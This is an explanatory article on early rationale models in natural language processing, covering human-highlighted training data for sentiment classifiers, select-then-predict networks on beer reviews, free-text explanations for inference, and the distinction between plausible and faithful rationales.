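# Early rationale models in natural language processing: selecting input text and writing explanations learned from people

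## What a rationale is and what it could show

In natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems to handle human language, a rationale is a justification that a person or a model gives for a label, such as "positive" for a film review or "false" for a factual claim. It can be a selection of words from the text or a newly written sentence. In 2007 researchers began collecting rationales from people as extra training data, and from 2016 they built neural networks that output their own rationales along with their predictions. These rationales are easy to read and often convincing, and a lot of later research tested whether they have much to do with how the model reached its answer.

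The following beer review is an invention, but it resembles the ones in a much-used dataset:

> Pours a cloudy straw colour and sits flat in the glass, without any foam. Smells lovely, though, like orange peel and fresh bread.

Suppose the task is to label the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance, and the right label is negative. An extractive rationale consists only of words from the input, here "cloudy", "flat in the glass" and "without any foam". A free-text rationale is a new sentence, such as "Drinkers expect bubbles and a head of foam, and this beer has neither." It includes what drinkers expect, which is missing from the review. A reader of the extractive rationale has to supply that step.

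Papers use different terms for rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and called the extractive kind "highlights". They took the word from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who objected that "rationale" implies a humanlike intention that a model does not have. The objection is fair, but researchers still use "rationale". Papers also call free-text rationales "natural language explanations" and "abstractive rationales".

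### Form and training

*From outputs to insights*, a survey of the field by Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024), distinguishes the form of a rationale from the question of whether the model learned from human rationales. The two are easy to confuse, partly because very different projects have used the word "rationale".

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used "rationales" to mean passages that people highlight. Their annotators (the people who label training data) marked the words and phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away. A learning algorithm used these marks during training. The trained classifier output only "positive" or "negative", without a rationale.

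The best-known model that outputs extractive rationales came from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Unlike the earlier work, it learned to highlight text without human highlights to copy, using only beer reviews and the reviewers' star ratings. One part of the model selects words, a second part predicts the rating from those words alone, and training favours accurate predictions from short, connected selections. Lei and colleagues used human annotations only for testing. People had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discusses in about 1,000 reviews, and these marks were used to check whether the model's words came from the right sentences. The marks recorded only the topic of each sentence, not which words justified a rating.

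Most free-text models, by contrast, learned from explanations written by people. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write explanations for roughly 570,000 labelled pairs of sentences, then trained neural networks to produce such explanations word by word. Mendez Guzman and colleagues find that most studies of free-text rationales relied on human explanations, and attribute this to the difficulty of generating coherent and accurate text. Human explanations were probably also needed because rewarding a network only for correct labels doesn't specifically train it to write English, whereas words copied from a review are at least readable.

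These pairings are common in the field, but there are exceptions. For *ERASER*, a shared collection of datasets and scores for comparing models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) adapted the 2016 selection model to learn from human highlights. Whether a model learned from people's rationales affects what we can conclude when its own rationales look like a person's. Lei and colleagues' model had no human selections to copy, so where its choices match people's, that is some evidence about which words help to predict the rating. But a network trained on half a million human explanations can be expected to produce human-looking explanations whatever its predictions depend on.

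### The two recurring tasks

Beer and film reviews are used in sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. The task is harder than it sounds because a mostly critical review can still end by recommending the film, as Zaidan and colleagues noted in their work with 2,000 film reviews.

McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered about 1.6 million beer reviews from BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel separately and then give an overall score. (Wiegreffe and Marasović left this dataset out of their review because it had since been retracted.) A reviewer can like the smell and dislike the look, as in the invented example, but the ratings usually rise and fall together. McAuley and colleagues report an average correlation between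 aspects of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A model that has to predict the rating for look can therefore do fairly well by relying on words that praise the smell, even though a person would not call those words evidence about the look.

The other task is natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, which researchers call "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the standard dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions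 gave the examples that there are animals outdoors (entailed), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradicted). The couch sentence contradicts the caption only if both describe the same dogs at the same moment, and Bowman and colleagues tied each pair to a single scene largely to remove this kind of doubt. The dataset contains 570,152 pairs, to which Camburu and colleagues later added their explanations.

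A few highlighted words are usually enough to justify a sentiment label. They are often not enough for inference, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* with an example from the e-SNLI data. The premise describes a child laughing in a swing while a woman stands behind her, the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter, and the label is neutral. Highlighting "mother" and "daughter" shows which words matter, but the reader still has to work out why. The human free-text explanation gives the reason: a child need not be a daughter, and a woman need not be a mother.

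### Sufficiency, plausibility and faithfulness

A rationale is sufficient if it alone supports the same prediction as the full input. Lei and colleagues required their selections to be sufficient and short. In the beer review, "flat in the glass, without any foam" is sufficient because a reader who saw only those words would still call the opinion of the beer's appearance negative. A rationale is comprehensive if removing it leaves little evidence for the label. Those words are not comprehensive, because "cloudy" would remain as evidence.

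Human rationales are not always sufficient. When Camburu and colleagues collected highlights for neutral pairs, they allowed annotators to mark words only in the hypothesis. But a reader who sees only "mother" and "daughter" cannot tell that the premise leaves the matter open. A rationale can also be sufficient for a model but not for a person. Given the correlations in the beer data, a model might predict a good rating for look from "smells lovely" alone, though a person would find no evidence about the look in those words.

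The other two properties are plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing a rationale is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers often estimate plausibility by measuring how much a model's rationale overlaps with a human one. They have since disputed exactly how to define and measure faithfulness, but even this rough definition shows that a rationale can have one property without the other.

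According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a rationale can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct. In a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reproduces, Camburu makes a related distinction between a good argument for the true answer and an accurate account of how the model decided.

In one of Bowman and colleagues' pairs, the premise is that a man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country, and the hypothesis is that the man is sleeping. The label is contradiction. A model might output this label with the rationale "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." The sentence is true, it justifies the label, and a person might well have written it.

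Camburu and colleagues describe a finding by Gururangan and others that certain words in this dataset's hypotheses give the label away. "Sleeping", for example, turns up mostly in contradictions. A model that receives only the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, while guessing would get about a third. Suppose the imagined model chose "contradiction" only because of the word "sleeping". It would have chosen the same label if the premise had described a man lying in bed with his eyes closed. The inspection of the uniform had no influence on the label, so the rationale is plausible but not faithful. A faithful rationale would have been the single word "sleeping", which hardly anyone would find convincing.

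According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, a large network trained both to choose labels and to imitate human explanations could in principle learn each task well without using the same information for both. It might therefore use the premise to write that sentence but ignore the premise when choosing the label.

### What people wanted from rationales

Researchers originally hoped that rationales would let models learn from fewer labelled examples. Because a label applies to a whole text, the label "negative" on the beer review doesn't show whether "flat" or "orange peel" was responsible, and a learning algorithm needs many more reviews to determine this. Zaidan and colleagues proposed that annotators mark the responsible words. Annotators already have to read the text and form a view of it, so marking their reasons should not take much more effort. Faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose.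 The rationales are useful if they improve accuracy for the same amount of annotation, even if the trained model never produces an explanation.

Later researchers also wanted justifications that a user could check. Lei and colleagues give the example of medicine, where predictions can affect the choice of treatment and someone must be able to verify the basis for them. Camburu and colleagues chose ordinary language for their explanations partly because end users understand it easily. In the beer example, a user who gets "negative for appearance" with the words "flat in the glass" can quickly confirm the prediction. If the words were "orange peel", the user would have good reason to distrust it.

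Better decisions by users do not prove that a rationale is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system than without it, although the highlights have no connection with how it reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between convincing rationales and correct predictions would produce some of the same benefit.

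Third, people wanted rationales to show how a model decides, which they can do only if they are faithful. Camburu and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but did so by relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful rationale would have revealed this. A rationale learned from people would probably have hidden it, because no annotator would give "Host" as a reason for classifying a text as atheist. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that models that learn from human rationales tend to produce friendlier ones, but that these may misrepresent the models' behaviour.

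Extractive rationales look better suited to this third purpose, at least in designs like that of Lei and colleagues. The part of the model that makes the prediction receives only the selected words, so an observer knows which words it could use, though not how it used them or why the other part selected them. An observer has no such knowledge when a model writes its rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg write that when a text generator is trained on human explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They describe a hypothetical judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a rationale, and takes the rationale for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful rationale may be the worst case in that situation, since the judge could act on it in a decision with legal consequences.

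## 2007 to 2016: Human highlights as extra training data

For their 2007 experiments on film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a standard learning method of the time, with one weight for each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks. A review's score was the sum of the weights of the distinct words in it, apart from a constant and an adjustment for length. A score above zero meant "positive". The aim of training was to find small weights that gave every positive review a score of at least 1 and every negative review at most −1. The highlights were meant to help separate words of opinion from words that merely happened to be common in favourable reviews.

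### Contrast documents

Suppose an annotator has highlighted "the romance was enchanting" in a positive review. Deleting only that phrase produces a contrast document. It is probably still a positive review, but it contains less evidence, so a good classifier should be less sure of the label. A review with eight highlights yields eight contrast documents, each missing one highlighted phrase.

Zaidan and colleagues wrote this expectation into the training as a constraint:

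$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu\,(1-\xi)$$

Here $x$ is the original review, $v$ is the contrast document and $w$ is the list of weights, so $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot v$ are the two documents' scores. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, so for a negative review the deletion should raise the score. The margin $\mu$ is how much the score should change. The slack $\xi$, which cannot be negative, is the shortfall as a fraction of the margin.

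Suppose the margin is 0.5 and a positive review scores 1.2 before the deletion and 0.9 after it. The score has fallen by 0.3, which is 0.2 less than required. The slack is 0.4, because 0.2 is 40% of the margin. If the score had fallen to 0.7 or lower, the slack would have been zero.

Training then minimises a total cost:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}$$

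The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises reviews that miss their ordinary target of 1 or −1, and the third penalises contrast documents whose scores are too close to the original's. If $C_{\text{contrast}}$ is 1, the phrase in the example adds 0.4 to the objective. Larger weights for "romance" and "enchanting" would reduce this penalty but might increase others, for instance if "romance" is also common in negative reviews. The weights of "the" and "was" hardly matter, because both words almost certainly occur elsewhere in the review and so remain in the contrast document.

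Because the score is a sum, the fall of 0.3 is just the combined weight of the words that disappeared. Dividing it by the margin gives 0.6, and the constraint becomes the familiar requirement that a positive example should score at least 1, which this one misses by 0.4. Zaidan and colleagues could therefore give each deleted phrase to standard software as a small extra training example with the same label as the review. (DeYoung and colleagues later based one of ERASER's scores on the same kind of deletion.)

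### The film-review experiment

One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 film reviews, marking an average of eight to nine phrases in each. The remaining 200 served as the test set. With 1,600 training reviews, the ordinary support vector machine classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly, and the version with contrast documents 92.2%. The second version made about a third fewer errors, but with such a small test set the difference is only about seven reviews. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was still 91.7%.

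Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Four people labelled 50 reviews without highlighting, then labelled and highlighted another 50. After adjusting for review length, adding highlights took three of them about 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 times as long as labelling alone. It took the fourth, who had been very quick at labelling alone, 4.5 times as long. As Zaidan and colleagues had hoped, the extra time was modest given that each review gained 5 to 11 highlighted phrases.

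If highlighting doubles the time spent on each review, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long to annotate as 1,600 plain ones. The highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and the plain ones 88.5%, but Zaidan and colleagues cautioned that their experiments did not establish that extra highlights helped significantly more than extra documents. Highlighting only some of the reviews was probably a better use of time. With 800 reviews, highlighting half of them gave 89.2%, almost the same as highlighting all.

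They also trained ordinary support vector machines on incomplete reviews and tested them on intact ones. Removing the highlighted phrases from the training reviews made the classifier much worse, which suggests that the annotator had marked much of the useful evidence. But training on only the highlighted phrases made it even worse.

This may seem odd, because a phrase such as "don't go see this movie" is far clearer evidence than a plot summary. Zaidan and colleagues attribute this to subtle patterns in the unmarked text that also help. A word that no annotator would mark may still be somewhat more common in good reviews than in bad ones, and a classifier trained only on highlights cannot learn this if the word never occurs in them. A second reason is probably that the test reviews consist mostly of text that nobody would highlight, and training only on highlights provides no such text to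 correct accidental weights. For example, if "hospital" happens to occur in one damning phrase, it keeps its negative weight. Contrast documents avoid both problems because the full reviews stay in the training set. The resulting classifier is more accurate partly because it still depends on words that a person would not give as reasons.

### A model of the annotator

Deletion doesn't suit every kind of evidence. In a picture of the digit 8, a person might mark the point where the lines cross as the reason why it is not a 0. Turning those pixels white or black would create new shapes instead of simply removing evidence. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore replaced contrast documents with a statistical model of how people highlight. For each training review, their method tries to make this product large:

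$$p_\theta(y \mid x)\; p_\phi(r \mid x, y, \theta)$$

The first factor is an ordinary classifier with weights $\theta$, which gives the probability of the label $y$ for the review $x$. The second is the probability that an annotator would produce the highlights $r$, given the review, the label and the classifier's weights. The parameters $\phi$ describe the annotator's habits. An additional prior term gives more weight to some values of $\theta$ and $\phi$ than others before any data are considered.

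The second factor is based on the assumption that people tend to highlight words with large weights in favour of the label. If $a$ is a word's weight in that direction, highlighting the word adds $B(a) = (\log(1+e^{10a}) - \log 2)/10$ to a relevance total. A word with a weight of 0.5 adds about 0.43, one with a weight of zero adds nothing, and one with a weight of −0.5 subtracts about 0.07. So when an annotator highlights "enchanting", training can make that highlight more probable by raising the word's weight, even if the labels alone provide little evidence for a higher weight.

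People also highlight words that are not evidence, usually because they prefer to mark whole phrases. The model accounts for this by learning that a word is more likely to be highlighted if its neighbour is, and that highlights often start or stop at punctuation. The classifier therefore doesn't need to give "the" a large weight to explain why it was highlighted in "the romance was enchanting". Zaidan and Eisner gave $\phi$ parameters only for general highlighting style, not for particular words. Otherwise the model could have explained the highlight on "enchanting" as this annotator's tendency to mark that word, and the classifier would have learned nothing from it.

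At test time, the model uses only the first factor to predict labels. Zaidan and Eisner report significant accuracy gains for each annotator whose highlights they tested, and larger benefits than from contrast documents. Fitting each annotator's habits separately also helped, which makes sense because annotators differ so much. In the 2007 timing study, the tersest annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough more than 11. A few phrases appeared as evidence for opposite labels. One annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support "positive", and another highlighted part of the same passage to support "negative".

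### Rationales without annotators

If highlights work by pointing out opinion words, a list of opinion words might do the same job. Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) tested this in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, using the same film reviews and contrast method. Their substitutes for a human annotator included OpinionFinder, an existing program that marks positive and negative expressions, and a list of about 8,000 words with their usual polarity. With each, they selected whole sentences and kept only those whose polarity matched the review's label. As a check, they also selected a quarter of the sentences at random.

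| Source of the rationales | Overlap with human highlights (F-score, out of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.56% |
| Human annotator | – | 91.61% |
| OpinionFinder | 49.5 | 91.78% |
| Word list | 52.6 | 91.39% |
| Random sentences | 27.3 | 90.00% |
| OpinionFinder and human annotator | – | 92.50% |

Both kinds of automatic rationale were about as useful as the human ones, with no statistically significant differences, although they matched the human ones only moderately well. One likely reason is that a person's best evidence is not always good evidence for a classifier that adds up single words. In a positive review of *That Thing You Do!*, the human annotator highlighted the remark that the film is "just about impossible to hate". Any reader takes this as praise, but "impossible" and "hate" look negative as separate words. OpinionFinder did not select the sentence.

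More surprisingly, random sentences gave nearly half the improvement that human highlights gave. This may be because each sentence deleted to make a contrast document acts as a small extra training example with the review's label, and a random sentence from a positive review is somewhat more likely to contain praise than one from a negative review. Some of the gain that Zaidan and colleagues measured may therefore come from the extra examples rather than the annotator's choice of phrases. On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, random sentences did about as well as the more careful selections. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect this is because product reviews are short and full of opinions, so almost any sentence is a reasonable rationale. On the film reviews, however, human highlights were significantly better than random sentences, and adding them to OpinionFinder's gave the best result.

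### A neural network that weighs sentences

*Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) introduced the first neural text classifier to learn from highlights. Unlike these earlier classifiers, it also output a rationale. A convolutional network applies learned pattern detectors to every short run of words (here three, four or five) and keeps each detector's strongest response. This gives a vector, or list of numbers, for each sentence.

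The network first learns to sort sentences into those that people highlighted in positive reviews, those that people highlighted in negative reviews, and all others. It then learns to classify whole reviews from a weighted sum of their sentence vectors. Each sentence's weight is the higher of its probabilities of being a positive or a negative rationale. A sentence of praise with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05 gets a weight of 0.8, while a plot sentence with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05 gets a weight of 0.1 and has much less influence. After making a prediction, the model can display the sentences with the highest probabilities as its rationale.

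Zhang and colleagues compared this network with one that learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone, a technique called attention. On the film reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 86.69% to 90.43%. The other four datasets contained reports of clinical trials, and the task was to judge whether some aspect of the trial, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, was likely to have biased its results. The reports had about 300 sentences each, and experts had marked fewer than one sentence per report on average. On these datasets, the network with highlights was 2.2 to 6.3 points more accurate than the one with attention.

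The same experiments included a new implementation of the 2007 method. It improved a single-word support vector machine from 86.44% to 88.89% on the film reviews, which confirms the original finding on a larger set of test reviews. On the clinical reports, it beat the better of two ordinary support vector machines by at most half a point on two datasets and trailed it by one to two points on the others. So the benefit of contrast documents did not carry over to these much longer texts, although highlights still helped when the network could use them to weigh sentences.

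The sentences with the highest probabilities are not necessarily those that influenced the prediction most, although Zhang and colleagues say that they are by construction. A high probability gives a sentence's vector more weight in the sum, but the final part of the network may make little use of what that vector contains. Many sentences with small weights can also outweigh one with a large weight. In a 300-sentence report, 290 sentences with weights of 0.02 would have a combined weight of 5.8, while no single sentence can have a weight above 1.

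Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, tested whether people prefer the rationales of this network to those of the attention version. Judges recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a film review with its label and two sets of three highlighted sentences, one from each network. They chose the set that better supported the label or rated the two as equal. They preferred the set from the network trained on human highlights for 43.47% of the reviews, preferred the attention network's set for 20.48%, and rated the two as equal for 36.14%. In one positive review, the attention network picked two sentences about the plot and its social setting, while the other network picked sentences that praised the acting and the filmmaking.

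This test measures plausibility, which favours a network trained on human highlights. The judges saw only the 166 test reviews that both networks had classified correctly, and they had no information about how either network reached its prediction. Strout and colleagues also looked at some of the reviews that both networks had got wrong. In these, the network trained on highlights tended to select sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the attention network more often selected sentences that supported the right one, though they call the sample too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, users would find it harder to notice mistakes by the network trained on highlights, even though its rationales are more convincing.

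### How the promise of better learning has held up

The early gains were hard to repeat with BERT and similar networks, which learn from large amounts of general text before being trained on a particular task. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested BERT on three datasets: MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct; FEVER, where it checks a claim against a Wikipedia extract; and e-SNLI. They first tried the most direct use of human highlights, training one BERT to select the words that people had highlighted and a second to predict the label from those words. This method was less accurate than a BERT trained on labels alone on MultiRC (67.0% versus 68.1%) and e-SNLI (87.8% versus 89.7%), but more accurate on FEVER (90.7% versus 90.2%).

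To find out why, Carton and colleagues gave the human highlights directly to a BERT model they had trained on full texts. This raised accuracy on MultiRC from 68% to 74%, so the highlights did contain useful information. But the benefit disappeared once about 40% of the highlighted words were missing, while adding an equal number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy much less. Training a selector to match the highlights word for word penalizes both mistakes equally. The highlights also varied in quality. For about a quarter of the MultiRC examples, BERT gave the wrong answer from the highlights alone, although it answered 27% of these correctly from the full text.

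Carton and colleagues then changed the training so that it penalized missing a highlighted word more than selecting an extra one, and tried selecting whole sentences. They also tried giving the second BERT the full text, with the selected words tagged as important. The best combinations were more accurate, reaching 71.2% on MultiRC, 91.5% on FEVER and 90.1% on e-SNLI, though the gain on e-SNLI is not statistically significant. These were the best of 72 variants on each of the first two datasets and of 36 on e-SNLI, so the figures may be slightly inflated. All three used the tags, which made their rationales weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the second BERT could use any word in the text.

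None of the three datasets involves sentiment, a limitation Carton and colleagues acknowledge, so their results do not contradict the findings on film reviews. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) offers a more general reason for the smaller gains, arguing that a large pretrained network may already have learned, or be able to infer, whatever a person could explain about a task. Before training, the support vector machine of 2007 had no information that distinguished "enchanting" from any other word, and a highlight helped to supply it. BERT's pretraining text already included many uses of the word as praise.

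Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which explanations contained information that a network lacked. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. The first two entries determine which numbers to compare, according to a secret table. In one example, the list begins with 962 and 1, which means comparing how often 80 and 40 occur. The explanation gives the table's entry for 962. A network that could look up explanations from earlier examples got more than 95% of the labels right, while networks without explanations stayed below 65%. The same method brought no improvement on three real datasets, including e-SNLI with its written explanations. Explanations can help a network, but only if they contain information that the task requires and that the network cannot easily learn from the labelled examples.

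In November 2025, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens published a broader comparison, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They trained four networks, all small by current standards, on 14 versions of six classification tasks, penalising each network when its attention weights differed from the human highlights. Averaged over three runs, this improved results on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the network. Many of these improvements were too small or unstable to rely on. By the paper's reported percentages, only 10 of the 56 combinations of network and task version improved consistently, and half of those used BERT.

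The highlights improved BERT's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by 14% when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. This fits the original idea that highlights can steer a classifier away from accidental patterns, since vocabulary tied to one topic doesn't help on another. But the other three networks showed no such benefit on new topics.

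Kamp and colleagues had also expected sufficient highlights to help more, but they found no reliable relationship between sufficiency and benefit. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, highlights that included every word marked by any annotator mostly worked better than highlights that included only the words marked by all annotators. This agrees with Carton and colleagues' finding that missing evidence does more harm than a few unnecessary words.

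## 2016 to 2019: Models that select the text they predict from

Highlights take time to collect, and most datasets have none. The 2016 model of Lei and colleagues needs only labels. It has the basic form of a select-then-predict model. One neural network, the selector, picks words from the beer review, and a second, the predictor, estimates the rating from those words. Lei and colleagues call these the "generator" and the "encoder", respectively.

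### From review to rating

The selector is a recurrent network, which means that it processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. One pass runs forwards and another runs backwards, so each word comes with a summary of the text on either side. The selector combines the two into a probability of keeping the word:

$$p(z_t = 1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\cdot[\overrightarrow{h}_t;\overleftarrow{h}_t] + b\big)$$

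Here $x$ is the review, and $z_t$ is 1 if the model keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The two summaries are $\overrightarrow{h}_t$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_t$, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the summaries include context, "light" can get a high probability in a remark about a beer's colour and a low one in a remark about its taste.

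The selector then makes a random draw for each word to decide whether to keep it. If "foam" has a probability of 0.9, the selector keeps it about nine times out of ten. The results form the mask, a string of ones for kept words and zeros for dropped ones. In the simpler version of the model, the draws are independent. The other version has an extra recurrent layer that keeps track of earlier draws, so it can make "any" more likely to be kept once the mask includes "without".

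The predictor is another recurrent network with its own weights. It receives the words that the mask keeps, but not the selector's running summaries, which would carry information about the dropped words. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and Lei and colleagues rescaled the star ratings to the same range.

Training tries to lower a cost with three parts:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = (\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

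The first part is the squared difference between the predicted rating $\hat y$ and the reviewer's rating $y$. The second adds $\lambda_1$ for every word kept. The third adds $\lambda_2$ for every point where the mask switches between keeping and dropping words. In the beer experiments, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$.

Suppose the selector keeps "without any foam" in the invented review from the introduction. This phrase has three words, with one break before it and one after, so the penalty is $3\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, or $7\lambda_1$. If the selector keeps "cloudy", "flat" and "foam" instead, it still keeps three words but makes six breaks, so the penalty is $3\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_2$, or $15\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.0003, one of the values that Lei and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.0021 and 0.0045.

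These numbers are small, but so are the prediction errors. Missing the rating by half a star is an error of 0.1 on the rescaled range, which adds 0.01 to the loss. If the phrase "without any foam" led to an error of that size, the three scattered words would be the better choice only if they reduced it to less than about 0.44 stars. Keeping an entire review of average length, about 145 words, would add more than 0.04. Better accuracy could not normally make up for that, because a network that read the full text had an average squared error of only about 0.009.

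### Learning from random masks

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor because its output varies smoothly with its weights once the mask is fixed. Gradient descent can't train the selector directly, because each word is either selected or not, and a tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves the mask unchanged.

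The average cost over all possible masks does vary smoothly, because the selector's weights change how probable each mask is. But a review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible masks, a number with 44 digits, so nobody can compute this average directly. Lei and colleagues estimated its gradient from a few random masks. Write $p(z)$ for the probability of a mask and $c(z)$ for its cost. The gradient with respect to the selector's weights is

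$$\nabla \sum_z p(z)\,c(z) = \sum_z c(z)\,\nabla p(z) = \sum_z p(z)\,c(z)\,\nabla\log p(z)$$

The last step uses the fact that the gradient of $\log p(z)$ is the gradient of $p(z)$ divided by $p(z)$. The result is an average of $c(z)\,\nabla\log p(z)$ over masks, so averaging this product over a few masks drawn by the selector gives an estimate of the gradient. Researchers call this method REINFORCE or the score-function estimator. It is correct on average, but individual estimates can be far off.

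A selector with only one word to choose shows why. Let $s$ be the input to $\sigma$, and suppose it gives the word a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.01 if the model keeps the word and 0.03 if it drops it, so training should raise $s$. The gradient of $\log p(z)$ with respect to $s$ is 0.5 for keeping the word and −0.5 for dropping it, so the two possible estimates are $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$ and $0.03 \times (-0.5) = -0.015$. Their average is −0.005, and since training moves against the gradient, $s$ rises on average. But half the time the draw keeps the word, and the estimate is then positive because the loss is above zero, so training lowers $s$ and makes the better choice less likely.

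*Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022), a survey of methods for training networks that make hidden choices, describes subtracting a baseline from the cost as a common remedy. With a baseline of 0.02, the two estimates become $(-0.01)\times 0.5$ and $0.01\times(-0.5)$. Both equal −0.005, so the noise is gone. Lei and colleagues mention such techniques as a possible improvement.

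In a real review, a baseline removes only part of the noise. The loss is a single number for the whole mask, so it doesn't show which words helped the prediction. If a mask happens to include both "flat" and "orange" and the predicted rating for look is accurate, the update makes the selector more likely to choose both words. The selector learns to distinguish them only after many masks, some with "flat" and some with "orange". In Lei and colleagues' training runs, both versions of the selector chose poorly during the first few passes through the data and then improved quickly. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) also criticise the method for its high variance and its sensitivity to settings such as $\lambda_1$, which researchers have to fix in advance.

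### The beer-review experiment

Because the ratings for different aspects rise and fall together, the model might have learned to predict look from praise of the smell. To reduce this risk, Lei and colleagues filtered the reviews before training. For each aspect, they fitted a linear formula that predicted its rating from the other four, and collected the reviews with the largest prediction errors, like the invented one with a poor look and a lovely smell. They stopped adding reviews when the correlations between ratings began to rise sharply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste from this experiment because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 0.5 after filtering.

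The sentence labels in the 994 test reviews are more reliable than most crowdsourced labels. McAuley and colleagues first tried workers on Mechanical Turk, who agreed with the researchers' own labels for only about 30% of sentences. They then recruited two people who could answer simple questions about beer. Each labelled all of the reviews, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

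The main measure was precision, the percentage of the model's chosen words that came from sentences about the right aspect. The comparison included a support vector machine and an attention model that weighs single words instead of sentences, and Lei and colleagues took the words with the highest weights from each. They adjusted the settings so that all the methods chose about the same amount of text. This was 13% or 14% of the words for appearance, and 7% for smell and for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

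| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector with independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Selector that tracks earlier draws | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The selectors clearly outperformed attention, and making each choice depend on earlier ones made little difference. In a separate experiment, a model that predicted the ratings of all aspects together from a small part of each review was nearly as accurate as a network given the full text.

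Precision is a lenient measure here. In the invented review, "straw colour" would count as a correct choice for appearance, just like "flat", because both occur in the sentence about how the beer looks. But "straw colour" is no reason for a negative rating. Precision also does not fall when the model leaves relevant words out, so a selector that kept only the word "foam" would score 100%. The results therefore show that the model found the right part of the review, but not that it picked the words that justify the rating.

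The figures also depend on the conditions of the experiment. Other researchers rebuilt the model and repeated the test in 2019, and they got almost the same precision. But later papers using the beer data report much lower precision for the same design. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), its precision on three beer datasets ranges from 29.1% to 46.2% with about 10% of the text selected, even though it predicts at least 96% of the labels correctly. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) reports 40.0% for appearance and 49.1% for smell when the networks are based on BERT. These tests differ from the original, for example by using labels instead of numerical ratings, so they don't contradict it. They show that a select-then-predict model can be very accurate while most of the words it selects come from the wrong sentences.

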